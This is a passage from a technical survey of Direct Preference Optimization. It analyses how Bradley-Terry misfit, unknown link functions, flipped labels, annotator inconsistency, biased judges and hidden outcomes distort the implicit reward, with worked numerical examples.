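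The mix of comparisons matters for the same reason it does when a policy has limited capacity. The fit is a KL projection that gives more weight to the pairs annotators compare often, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the true choice probabilities are. Here, however, no policy can match the target, so using a larger model does not remove the compromise.

They checked this on synthetic data. They took a set of choice probabilities that followed Bradley-Terry and built a second set that did not follow it but had the same best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were within about 0.10 of the best-fitting scores for the first set and 0.07 for the second. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. The scores converge whether or not the model is right, so finding that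 they stay stable as the sample grows is no evidence that a utility exists.

### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues turn the triangle condition into a measure of misfit. Draw three responses independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons, add up the log-odds around the triangle, square the sum and average over many draws:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big].$$

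They call this the triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when the choices follow Bradley-Terry, apart from responses that never come up.

The scores that minimize squared error in the log-odds give each response its average log-odds against a randomly drawn opponent. The remaining mean squared error is exactly 𝓘/3. In the 70% example, with the three responses equally likely, 𝓘 is 0.16 and the best scores have gaps of 0.56, 0.56 and 1.13, close to what DPO finds. Each gap differs from the pair's actual log-odds by 0.28.

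Their main theorem concerns the DPO loss itself. Let s* be the best score just described, and let Δ_s be the difference that a score s assigns to a pair. For any class S of scores, the lowest excess loss (the loss above what perfect choice probabilities would give) satisfies

$$\inf_{s\in S}\,\text{excess}(s) \;\le\; \frac18\,\inf_{s\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big] + \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

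The first term measures how well the class can express s*, and the second depends only on people's choices. If all true and predicted choice probabilities also lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²𝓘/6. Both bounds come from the curvature of the logistic loss, which is at most 1/4 everywhere and at least δ² within that range.

In the example, the excess loss is 0.0056 if draws that pair a response with itself count as zero. With δ = 0.24, the lower bound is 0.0015 and the upper bound is 0.0066. An intermediate step in the proof has δ(1 − δ) in place of δ², and using that would raise the lower bound to 0.0048.

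Wills and colleagues then let the score be a neural network of growing width and depth. As the network grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second does not change. More labels reduce only a separate estimation error. As with the tabular policy, the second term remains because score differences cancel around a triangle however the scores are computed, while the log-odds do not.

The conclusion is sound, but the bounds are a poor guide to practice. How fast the first term shrinks depends on the number of dimensions d used to describe a prompt and response. With d = 1,000, even in the smoothest case considered, halving that term would require the product of width and depth to grow by a factor of about 10⁷⁵. The lower bound also requires capped scores, and it shrinks quickly as the cap rises. With scores between −5 and 5, it is less than a billionth of 𝓘. The cap seems to be needed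 only for the proof, since the three-response example has a positive floor without one.

The excess loss also limits errors in ordering. The implicit reward's accuracy at picking the response people prefer is below the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. However, a small shortfall in accuracy does not imply a small excess loss. In the 70% example, the shortfall is zero because all three pairs are in the right order, yet every difference is wrong, so high accuracy does not rule out a substantial triangle-curl.

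Wills and colleagues leave the estimation of triangle-curl from real labels to future work. A single triangle like the example would need about 80 labels on each of its three pairs before a sum of 0.85 was two standard errors from zero. Pooling many triangles would allow fewer labels on each, but noise inflates the squared sums on average, so an estimate would have to subtract the part due to randomness in people's choices. The theory also excludes pairs on which everyone agrees, because their log-odds are infinite.

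### Data that fit Bradley-Terry by construction

Pukdee and colleagues also ask what kind of dataset a Bradley-Terry utility can describe. Let P(y, y′) be how often a dataset records y as the winner and y′ as the loser for a given prompt. They prove that a utility fits exactly when some positive function h satisfies

$$\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

for every compared pair, in which case the utility is log h. One way to guarantee this is to draw winners from one distribution, p₊, and losers independently from another, p₋. The utility is then log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)), up to a constant.

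Suppose that p₊ assigns probability 0.3 to one response and 0.2 to another, while p₋ assigns them 0.1 and 0.4. The first beats the second with frequency 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and loses to it with frequency 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The odds are 6 to 1, and the log-odds of about 1.79 equal log(0.3/0.1) − log(0.2/0.4), or log 3 − log ½.

Developers can arrange this on purpose, for instance by labelling a strong model's answers as winners and a weak model's answers as losers. Bradley-Terry then holds exactly, although no annotator has judged anything. DPO recovers how much more often the strong model writes a response than the weak one does, which also reflects differences in length or tone that may not matter to anyone. A perfect Bradley-Terry fit therefore doesn't show that the recovered number measures quality.

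The converse of their theorem also holds, so any choice probabilities that follow Bradley-Terry could have come from two such independent distributions. They suggest using independence as a diagnostic, and they treat edited responses, such as a winner written by correcting the loser, as a warning sign. But the actual winners and losers can be dependent even when the choices follow Bradley-Terry. If a developer samples two responses from one model and an annotator chooses between them by Bradley-Terry, the winner and loser usually depend on each other, because a response's chance of winning depends on its opponent. A test for independence could therefore reject data that a utility fits perfectly. Checking the triangle condition avoids this error but requires repeated labels.

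### A utility with a different link

Now suppose a utility exists and people choose according to the cumulative normal distribution, as in the Thurstone-Mosteller model. DPO still takes the log-odds of the choice frequencies. The table shows the result when annotators compare each pair on its own, as in datasets with one pair per prompt.

| True difference | Choice frequency | Difference DPO recovers | After dividing by 1.67 |
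|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 3.76 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 6.61 | 3.96 |

Part of the discrepancy comes from a difference in units, and dividing by 1.67 removes it for the smallest difference. No single factor corrects all three rows, because the normal distribution has thinner tails than the sigmoid's logistic distribution. As the utility difference grows, the probability that the lower-utility response is preferred therefore falls faster under the normal distribution, and DPO fits an even larger reward difference.

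These errors also affect the policy. With β = 0.5, a true difference of 2 should multiply the reference odds by about 55, but a recovered difference of 3.76 multiplies them by about 1,800.

If all three comparisons belong to one prompt, as in the second row of the first table, DPO cannot fit them all exactly. With equal frequencies it recovers 1.73, 1.73 and 3.46 for true differences of 1, 1 and 2. The ratio is right only because the utilities are evenly spaced. The excess loss is about 0.0005, so detecting the wrong link from the loss would take a great many labels.

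### Learning without knowing the link

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, does not assume that the link function is known. In his model, people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability G(U(x, y₁) − U(x, y₂)), where G can be any cumulative distribution function but must be the same for every prompt and pair. He seeks the policy that maximizes expected utility while keeping its average divergence from the reference policy within a fixed limit κ. For the KL divergence, that policy is the RLHF optimum at β*, the value of β at which the average divergence equals κ.

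Let t be the first response's value of log(π*/π_ref) minus the second's, where π* is the optimal policy and π_ref is the reference policy. The utility difference is β*·t, so the probability of choosing the first response is G(β*·t). Since G is unknown, we can absorb β* into it and write the probability as Ψ(t), where Ψ is another unknown curve. Econometricians call this a single-index model. The prompt and the two responses affect the choice probability only through the index t, and a single curve converts t into that probability. A policy in the policy class can supply the right index only if the class contains the optimal policy.

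An unknown curve might seem to leave the sizes of the differences wide open, since one could stretch some differences and bend the curve to compensate. Kallus shows that comparisons among three or more responses prevent this. Suppose that another policy, with index t, explains the choices as well as the true index t* does, and that t* = m(t) for some nondecreasing function m. For any three responses, both indices add along the chain from the first to the second to the third. Writing a and b for the two steps under the alternative policy, we get

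$$m(a+b) = m(a) + m(b).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Its only nondecreasing solutions on an interval are straight lines through zero, m(a) = ka, so the alternative index is proportional to the true one. The labels therefore determine the utility up to one positive scale factor for the whole dataset and one additive constant for each prompt.

The argument requires steps a and b to range over whole intervals, and every pair in the triangle must have some chance of appearing in the data. Isolated examples aren't enough because different utilities can fit the same choice probabilities. For instance, three responses with utilities 0, 1 and 3 have differences of 1, 2 and 3. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2.5 have differences of 1, 1.5 and 2.5, but can give the same three choice probabilities with a different link function. Ruling out the second set takes many triangles of different sizes, usually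 from many prompts. The argument can't be used with only two responses to each prompt, because each prompt then gives only one difference and there is nothing to add.

Much depends here on the assumption that one curve relates utility differences to choice probabilities for every pair. If annotators read long answers less carefully, the same utility difference produces less reliable choices for long answers than for short ones, and one curve no longer fits both. Kallus discusses a weaker model that requires only that the better response win at least half the time, with noise that may vary from pair to pair. For flexible policy classes, the data then generally show which response is better but not by how much. DPO assumes that the noise is common to all pairs and that the curve has a specific shape.

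### Three estimators

Each of Kallus's three methods searches for the policy whose index best explains the labels, but they treat the unknown curve differently.

Profiled semiparametric preference optimization (PSPO) refits the curve for each candidate policy. It sorts the comparisons by index and finds the nondecreasing curve that makes the recorded labels most probable, by averaging neighbouring outcomes that are out of order. It then selects the policy with the highest resulting likelihood. In practice, training alternates between refitting the curve and taking gradient steps on the policy. Kallus proves that the exact method converges to the right policy, but not how fast. Refitting the curve can also make the loss surface rough.

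Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates the curve with a smooth regression of the labels on the index, then plugs the estimate into the likelihood. OSPO is built so that small errors in the curve affect the policy only through second-order terms, so a moderately good estimate is enough. But the regression doesn't force the curve to rise, and a policy that reverses every preference fits just as well with a falling curve. OSPO therefore needs a final check that the index correlates positively with the labels.

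Ranking SPO (RSPO) never estimates the curve. It takes one comparison that the first-listed response won and another that it lost, and favors policies that give the won comparison the higher index. An ordinary ranking objective checks only whether the winner of each comparison scores higher than the loser. RSPO also checks whether one difference is larger than another, which provides information about their size.

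RSPO's objective jumps in steps, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. Kallus's practical version replaces each step with a logistic loss,

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)}\right),$$

where s_i is the index of comparison i, taken in favour of its recorded winner. It resembles DPO with two comparisons in each term. The substitution brings the sigmoid back in, so the exact method's guarantee doesn't carry over, and in Kallus's experiments this version, like DPO, lost ground as the link moved away from the sigmoid.

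The guarantees also differ in how fast the error shrinks with more data. In one richer class of policies that Kallus analyzes, OSPO's error falls roughly as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while RSPO's guaranteed error falls only as n^(−1/12). By these bounds, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and about 4,000 times as much for RSPO.

None of these theorems covers a policy class that excludes the optimal policy. The choices still follow a single-index model, but each of the three methods finds its own best approximation, and these may differ. An unknown link is therefore a problem in addition to limited capacity.

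### Why a divergence budget makes the scale unnecessary

Ordinary DPO fixes β in advance, so the scale of the utility affects the optimal policy. A budget on the KL divergence from the reference removes this dependence. In the background section's example, the utilities are 0, 1 and 2 and the reference probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and their KL divergence from the reference is 0.30. If the utilities were 0, 2 and 4, the divergence at β = 1 would be 1.06. A budget of 0.30 would raise β to 2, which restores the original probabilities.

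The same holds for any positive scale and any prompt constants, so finding the optimal policy requires only what can be learned from the labels. After training, Kallus uses a separate set of prompts to find the β at which the learned policy's average divergence equals κ. This step needs no preference labels, and the error it adds shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of prompts. For a language model, he approximates the adjusted policy by mixing the next-token scores of the trained and reference models, an approximation that works well when the two models stay close.

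The missing scale also limits what one can infer about utilities from the policy. Differences in log(π/π_ref) equal utility differences divided by β*, and β* depends on the true scale of the utility, which the labels don't determine. One can learn that the utility gap between two responses is twice the gap between two others, even for different prompts, but not whether the gaps are 2 and 1 or 20 and 10. If the policy is otherwise right, knowing the true utility difference for one pair from other evidence would determine the scale for all pairs.

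## Errors in the preference labels

So far, we have assumed that every label records the choice the annotator made. Real datasets also contain label errors, which occur when someone clicks the wrong button, a tired annotator guesses, or a language model standing in for annotators misjudges an answer. These errors add to the randomness in choices that Bradley-Terry predicts and that DPO needs to measure the size of a utility difference. Both appear in the data as wins for the worse response, so they look alike.

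The proof of equality also shows what DPO learns from faulty labels. If annotators compare a pair on its own, the implicit reward difference converges to the log-odds of the recorded preference frequency, regardless of what produced that frequency. As before, we assume unlimited labels, Bradley-Terry choices and a tabular policy unless stated otherwise.

### Random flips

Suppose that an error reverses each label with the same probability e, below one half, whatever the pair. If people truly choose the better response a share p of the time, the data record it as the winner a share

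$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

of the time. The same frequencies would result if a share 2e of the labels came from people tossing a coin, so a flip rate of 10% is as harmful as getting one label in five from someone who never read the answers.

| True difference | Recovered, e = 0.1 | Recovered, e = 0.2 | Recovered, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
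| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Very small differences shrink by a factor of 1 − 2e. Large ones shrink more, because the recorded frequency can't exceed 1 − e and the recovered difference can't exceed log((1 − e)/e). If a judge always picks the better response and 10% of the labels are flipped, the recovered difference is 2.20 for every pair, which is finite only because of the flips and doesn't show how much better the better response is.

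The shrinkage also means that the log-odds no longer add. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, the recorded log-odds are 0.78 for A over B, 0.78 for B over C and 1.42 for A over C. The first two sum to 1.55 before rounding, so no set of scores fits all three. If the three pairs are compared equally often, DPO fits 0.74, 0.74 and 1.47. The misfit adds only about 0.0002 to the loss, and each pair would need roughly 3,300 labels before the gap between 1.55 and 1.42 reached two standard errors.

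Uniform flips thus have the same effect as an unknown link function, which Kallus's methods can handle up to a common scale. The flipped curve levels off at 10% and 90%, so it isn't a full cumulative distribution, but it can be extended to one outside the range of the utility differences if that range is bounded. Recovering the scale requires knowing the flip rate and assuming that preferences follow the sigmoid before flipping.

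### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a loss that undoes random flips on average. Write L(d) = −log σ(d) for the DPO loss when the implicit reward difference in favour of the recorded winner is d. Had the label gone the other way, the loss would have been L(−d). Their robust DPO loss (rDPO) is

$$\hat L(d) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(d) - e\,L(-d)}{1-2e}.$$

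This works because the loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on the clean label. Suppose a label was correct before any flip, and d is the difference in favour of its true winner. With probability 1 − e the label is not flipped and contributes the numerator above. With probability e it is flipped, which swaps L(d) and L(−d) in the numerator. In the average, the L(−d) terms cancel and the L(d) terms sum to ((1 − e)² − e²)L(d) = (1 − 2e)L(d). Dividing by 1 − 2e gives the loss on the clean label. The population loss is therefore the clean DPO loss, and minimizing it recovers the true utility differences.

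Since L(−d) − L(d) = d, the formula simplifies to

$$\hat L(d) = L(d) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,d.$$

The correction adds a constant to DPO's upward push on every recorded winner, including the wrong ones. At e = 0.1 the constant is 0.125, which is small compared with DPO's own push, which starts at 0.5. At e = 0.4 it is 2, larger than DPO's push can ever be. The pushes on wrong winners cancel against those on right ones only when averaged over many labels.

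An older and more popular remedy is label smoothing, also known as conservative DPO, which uses the loss (1 − e)L(d) + eL(−d). Because of the plus sign, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives σ(d) = e + (1 − 2e)q, which is the flip formula applied a second time. Label smoothing therefore shrinks the differences again, although correcting the label errors requires enlarging them.

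A developer can also maximize the probability of the recorded label, which gives the loss −log(e + (1 − 2e)σ(d)). Chowdhury and colleagues count this loss as biased too, because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. However, its minimum is at the true utility difference whenever the policy can express the utility. When the policy can't, the unbiased loss has an advantage because it gives the same compromise that clean labels would have given.

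| Loss, with e = 0.1 | Recovered when the true difference is 1 | When it is 2 | With one label per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.78 | 1.42 | Infinite |
| Label smoothing | 0.61 | 1.07 | 2.20 |
| rDPO | 1.00 | 2.00 | Infinite |
| Exact likelihood | 1.00 | 2.00 | Infinite |

The last column assumes that each response appears in only one pair. Label smoothing keeps d finite, but its value then depends only on e. rDPO's loss falls without limit as d grows, whereas DPO's loss can't go below zero.

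The corrected estimate is also less stable when labels are few. For a pair with ten labels and a true difference of 2, the DPO estimate from clean labels is infinite 28% of the time. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, nine or more recorded wins make the estimate with the rDPO correction infinite, which happens 39% of the time.

Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by capping the parameters. They show that a flip rate of e increases the error bound by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), so matching the accuracy of clean data takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%. The number of extra labels needed to estimate the size of a single difference depends heavily on the pair. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 on an even pair takes 400 clean comparisons, or 625 with 10% flips. With the same flip rate,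 the number rises from 950 to about 2,200 at a true difference of 2, and from 15,000 to about 330,000 at a difference of 5, where flips account for nearly all of the worse response's recorded wins.

In the main rDPO experiment, GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, and 40% of the preference labels were flipped at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. The poor result for label smoothing fits the double shrinkage. But before the flips, the higher-scoring review was always labeled as preferred, so the true target was an infinite difference rather than the gap between the classifier's scores. The experiment shows that rDPO produces good reviews despite many flips, but not whether the implicit reward had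 the right size.

### When nobody knows the flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. A wrong guess matters most for large utility differences. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.05, differences of 1 and 2 are estimated as 0.87 and 1.65. If the developer assumes 0.2, the first estimate is 1.44 and the second is infinite, because with 20% of labels flipped a response could win at most 80% of the time, and the better response in the second pair wins 80.5% of the time.

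The rate may also depend on which response is better. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted DPO* is the short way to refer to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), which uses one flip rate, ε₀, for labels that y₁ should win and another, ε₁, for labels that y₂ should win:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,p + \varepsilon_1\,(1-p).$$

Suppose y₁ is the longer response, and errors reverse 10% of the labels that should favour it and 30% of those that should favour the shorter one. Two equally good responses then have a recorded difference of 0.41 in favour of the longer one. If the shorter response is better by 1, the recorded difference in its favour is only 0.15. When the two error rates depend on the order in which annotators see the responses, randomizing the order makes the rates equal on average, but it doesn't remove a difference linked to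 length.

The paper derives weights for the training examples that would restore the optimum obtained with clean labels. These weights depend on the true log-odds, which the method estimates from the current policy's implicit reward difference. The implicit reward therefore helps correct the same labels it is learned from, so an early mistake can persist.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses logistic regression to predict each pair's rate from the two responses' lengths, probabilities under the model, and implicit rewards. It then trains on the exact likelihood with that rate, alternating between updates to the policy and the flip model.

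One theorem shows that if the flip model is accurate, training produces the same policy that clean labels would have. Another shows that the flip model converges quickly if the policy already predicts the true choice probabilities. Each theorem assumes what the other is meant to establish, so together they don't show that the alternating procedure finds both the correct policy and the correct flip model.

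Modeling the label flips may not always recover the true utility difference. A recorded frequency of 68.5% fits a difference of 0.78 with no flips, a difference of 1 with 10% flips, or a difference of 2 with 26% flips. Only the restrictions on the flip model make it possible to distinguish these cases. The flip model takes the size of the implicit reward difference as an input, and if the flip rate could be any function of that size, the model could reproduce the effect of any symmetric link function, and the scale of the utility would again be impossible to recover.

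In the experiments, Xu and colleagues used a randomly initialized rule to choose which pairs' labels to flip, and gave FA-DPO's flip model only the length features. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked clean UltraFeedback test pairs correctly.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
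| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

rDPO's fall below chance is a reason not to correct for random flips when the flips follow a rule. FA-DPO's advantage is impressive, although a fixed rule on a few features is close to a best case for a method that learns a rule from features. The flips harmed the model's writing much less than its implicit reward. DPO's win rate against its starting model was 67% with no added flips and 64% when 40% were added, though it dipped to 56% in between.

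### Finding the flipped labels one by one

Other recent methods try to identify which individual labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison its own weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that the label records the true choice rather than its opposite. At w = 1 the comparison trains as in DPO, at w = 1/2 it has no effect, and at w = 0 it counts as reversed. A penalty keeps w at 1 unless the label clearly conflicts with the model's ranking of the two responses.

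They also prove a limit on any such method. Even someone who knew the true difference d, and who considered a flip as likely as not, would misclassify a single label with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a difference of 1 and 12% at a difference of 2. The worse response sometimes wins without a flip, and no one can tell from one label whether that happened. Identifying every flip among n comparisons requires differences of order log n. For 10,000 comparisons that means differences above 9, at which the worse response wins about once in 10,000 times.

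Flipped labels are even harder to identify at realistic flip rates. If 10% of labels are flipped and a label contradicts a true difference of 1, the probability that it is a flip is only 23% by Bayes' rule. The probability is 45% at a difference of 2 and 94% at 5. A contradicting label is more likely to be a flip than an honest choice only when the difference exceeds log((1 − e)/e), where e is the flip rate. This threshold is 2.20 here, which is also the ceiling on the difference that uncorrected DPO can recover.

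Reversing suspicious labels below that point mostly removes honest choices, and the size of the estimated difference depends on how many of those there are. Reversing every contradicting label would send the estimate to infinity. The consistency theorem of Luo and colleagues is compatible with this. It guarantees the direction of the parameter vector, but not its length, for a linear model whose true differences grow faster than log n as data accumulate. In their experiments, the trained model had a higher win rate than a model trained with DPO on clean labels. Repairing flipped labels alone should at best match clean labels, so some of the gain probably comes from enlarging the differences.

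*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also uses the policy's own implicit reward difference to sort comparisons into clean, flipped and tied. It subtracts a running average from the difference, divides by a running standard deviation, and uses the result to weight a mix of the ordinary DPO loss, its reverse and a loss that pulls the difference towards zero. Because of the subtraction, a label can look suspicious even when the implicit reward favours the labelled winner, if the difference is smaller than usual. Luo and colleagues leave out the subtraction for that reason. Cho and colleagues say that the mixing weights aren't calibrated probabilities, so the final difference need not match the true utility difference. The method did train better models than DPO, with an average win rate against it of 60.5% over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best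 method.

Soft corrections can preserve size if the weights are right. According to Cho and colleagues, *RE-PO* reweights each label and its reverse in the style of expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for fitting models with hidden variables. In the textbook version, each label counts as correct with probability

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\sigma(d)}{(1-e)\,\sigma(d) + e\,\sigma(-d)}.$$

The gradient with these weights equals the gradient of the exact likelihood, so training again settles at the true utility difference if the flip rate is correct. Comparisons that the worse response truly won still count in the correct proportion.

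### How consistent the annotators are

Annotators who make no recording errors can still differ in how reliably they choose the response they think better. Kallus describes a choice as adding a random shock to each response's utility and picking the higher total. When the shocks have the shape that produces the sigmoid and their spread is proportional to T, people choose y₁ with probability σ((U(x, y₁) − U(x, y₂))/T). This is the earlier case of annotators with consistency k = 1/T, so DPO recovers U/T up to the prompt constant.

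The trained policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{U(x,y)}{\beta T} + \text{a constant for the prompt},$$

so it depends on β and T only through their product. Training with β = 0.1 on labels with T = 2 gives exactly the same policy as training with β = 0.2 on labels with T = 1. Someone who has the two models but not the training settings can't tell careless annotators from a strong penalty. Knowing β yields U/T, and separating U from T takes evidence from outside the choices, such as the stated payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected.

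If T is the same for every prompt, it only changes the unit of the implicit reward. If T varies between prompts, the unit varies too. Suppose that annotators are consistent about arithmetic, with T = 0.5, and inconsistent about poems, with T = 2. A utility difference of 1 then becomes an implicit reward difference of 2 on an arithmetic prompt and 0.5 on a poetry prompt. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 55 in arithmetic and by 2.7 in poetry, though the improvement is worth the same in both. A developer who keeps the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, believing them the most instructive, would therefore keep mostly poetry pairs.

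Analyzing the choices cannot reveal this, because for each prompt U/T is a valid Bradley-Terry utility, with log-odds that sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Within a prompt, the order of responses and the ratios between utility differences remain correct, but comparisons of size across prompts do not.

Pooled labels from annotators with different values of T may not follow Bradley-Terry, even if everyone shares the same utility. Suppose half of the labels on every pair come from people with T = 0.5 and half from people with T = 2. Utility differences of 1 and 2 then have recorded log-odds of 1.11 and 1.79, but under Bradley-Terry the second would be twice the first. If a dataset records who made each choice, T can be estimated separately for each person. Luo and colleagues point out that their likelihood, which has one weight per annotator, is the same as that of Crowd-BT, an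 older method for crowdsourced comparisons.

### Errors in a judge's scores

Many datasets take their labels from a language model that scores each response. Suppose this judge gives response y the score U(x, y) + ε(y), where the error ε(y) is fixed for each response and is at most δ in absolute value. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry with these scores, DPO recovers the score differences exactly, and each differs from the true utility difference by ε(y₁) − ε(y₂), which is at most 2δ in absolute value. The bound also holds for two responses connected only through a chain of comparisons, because the errors of the responses in between cancel. But two responses whose true utilities differ by less than 2δ may be ranked in the wrong order.

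Errors that are new for each comparison have a different effect. Suppose the judge's perceived difference is too high by 1 half of the time and too low by 1 the other half. A true difference of 1 then gives a recorded frequency of (σ(2) + σ(0))/2 = 0.69, and the recovered difference is 0.80. The errors average to zero, but the sigmoid flattens as the difference grows, so raising the perceived difference from 1 to 2 increases the frequency less than lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces it. True differences of 2 and 5 become 1.67 and 4.57. The shortfall levels off at about 0.43, so it is proportionally smallest for large differences, whereas flips cause the largest proportional shortfall there.

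Mohsin and colleagues have a theorem about errors of this kind. With N problems, K chains of reasoning for each, a class of reward functions of complexity D and a tolerated shortfall of ε in expected utility, they state that noisy scores require a number of samples of order

$$\left(NK\log K + \frac{D}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{N\delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\log\frac{1}{\eta},$$

where η is the allowed probability of failure. They assume that the errors are at most δ with high probability and independent across chains. If two chains differ by more than 2δ, the scores put them in the right order. For closer chains, the proof averages repeated scorings of the same chain until the noise is small enough.

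The proof works only if each rescoring of a chain brings a new error with a mean of zero. The stated assumption that errors are independent across chains does not guarantee this, because the judge could repeat the same error every time it scores a given chain, and averaging would not remove it. The theorem also concerns learning from the scores themselves, while DPO uses only which of two chains was preferred.

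To calibrate δ, Mohsin and colleagues had the judge rescore 200 chains with five random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.087, and doubling it gave δ ≈ 0.17. With 450 problems and a tolerance of 0.05, the noise term comes to 450 × 0.17² / 0.05² = 5,202 samples. They compare this with 450 × 8 × 3 = 10,800 for the ranking term and conclude that noise adds about 48%.

That percentage isn't an estimate of how much scoring is needed, because it is the ratio of two terms whose constants the theory doesn't specify. The calculation also drops a factor of 8 and a logarithm from the paper's inequality. With both restored and a 5% chance of failure, the inequality requires about 340 rescorings of each chain, compared with 12 per problem in the calculation. A less cautious calculation, which assumes normal errors, gives about 23 rescorings of each chain to bring one difference within 0.05 of its average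 value 95% of the time. For eight chains that is roughly 185 scores per problem, against 24 in the ranking term, so most of the scoring would go toward reducing noise for anyone who wants accurate differences.

The noise is also large relative to the score differences the method trains on. In the pairs for choosing a strategy, the median gap is 0.136, well under the 2δ = 0.34 at which the theorem guarantees the order. These pairs set the highest-scoring of eight chains against each of the others, which tends to select a chain whose score was raised by error. If all eight chains were equally good and their errors were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.087, the highest-scoring chain would still lead the others by 0.14 on average. The actual average on the ProofNet problems is 0.119, so either the scores used there were less noisy than in the calibration, or chains for the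 same problem share some of their errors, contrary to the independence assumption.

Noise drawn anew for each label can even determine the scale of the recovered utility. Suppose the judge rescored both chains for every label, with the same normal errors, and the higher-scoring chain always won. A true utility difference of 0.1 would then give the better chain 79% of the labels and produce an implicit reward difference of 1.34, about 13 times too large. The implicit reward difference would be even larger if the judge's scores varied less between rescorings.

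### Errors that do not average out

Rescoring with different seeds measures a judge's consistency, so it can't detect a bias that is the same for every seed. If a judge added 0.1 to every long answer, the standard deviation would still be 0.087. Cho and colleagues list length and confident wording among the superficial cues that influence preference labels.

Suppose a judge scores each response by its utility plus 0.5 for every 100 tokens, and one response has 0.5 less utility than another but is 200 tokens longer. The judge scores the longer response higher by −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so it wins 62% of comparisons. DPO's implicit reward difference converges to 0.5, although the true utility difference is −0.5, and more labels make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so they pass the triangle condition, and a policy that has learned the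 bias will predict the judge's future labels as well as any policy can.

If good answers in a dataset are as often short as long, the mean error may be zero, but the error on each pair of unequal length remains. Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Mohsin and colleagues found that four other language models ranked 400 chains much as their own judge did, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.80, which corresponds to disagreement on about one pair in ten, but judges that all favour length would agree just as well. Their judge's scores have a correlation of 0.23 with chain length despite a component that penalizes verbosity, but we can't tell from that correlation alone whether the longer chains were better.

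Methods that look for flipped labels can make a systematic error worse because they treat a label as suspect when it contradicts the current policy. Once the policy has learned to favour length, the suspect labels include the cases where a shorter and better answer won. In the method of Luo and colleagues, reversing the model's preferences and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged. Training can therefore reach either interpretation, depending on its starting point, which is an ordinary DPO fit to the same labels.

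Correcting this kind of bias requires comparisons designed to measure it. A developer could pad an answer without adding content and have the judge compare the two versions many times. If the padded version wins 60% of the time, the log-odds of 0.41 estimate how much that padding raises the judge's score. If readers find padding tiresome and would rate the padded version below the original, the judge's error is larger than 0.41.

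## Utility that annotators see only in part, or do not share

Annotators often can't see everything that matters. A program may fail in a way that only shows up later, or an agent may have done most of its work out of sight. Even annotators who see everything may want different things, but the dataset records their choices as if one person had made them all. DPO still converges to an implicit reward for each response, but that reward may not be anyone's utility. To separate these problems from the earlier ones, this section again assumes unlimited labels and a tabular policy.

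### When part of the outcome is hidden

Suppose response A is a program that does what the user asked, which is worth 1, but also leaks passwords, which is worth −2. Response B is a refusal, with visible and hidden values of 0. An annotator who ignores the leak chooses A 73% of the time, so DPO recovers a difference of +1 in favour of A, although the true difference is −1. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 7.4 when it should have divided them by 7.4.

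Annotators may also guess at what they can't see. Write V for the visible part of the utility and H for the hidden part, and suppose that people choose by expected utility given what they see. The implicit reward difference is then

$$V(y_1)-V(y_2)+\mathbb{E}[H\mid \text{what } y_1 \text{ shows}]-\mathbb{E}[H\mid \text{what } y_2 \text{ shows}].$$

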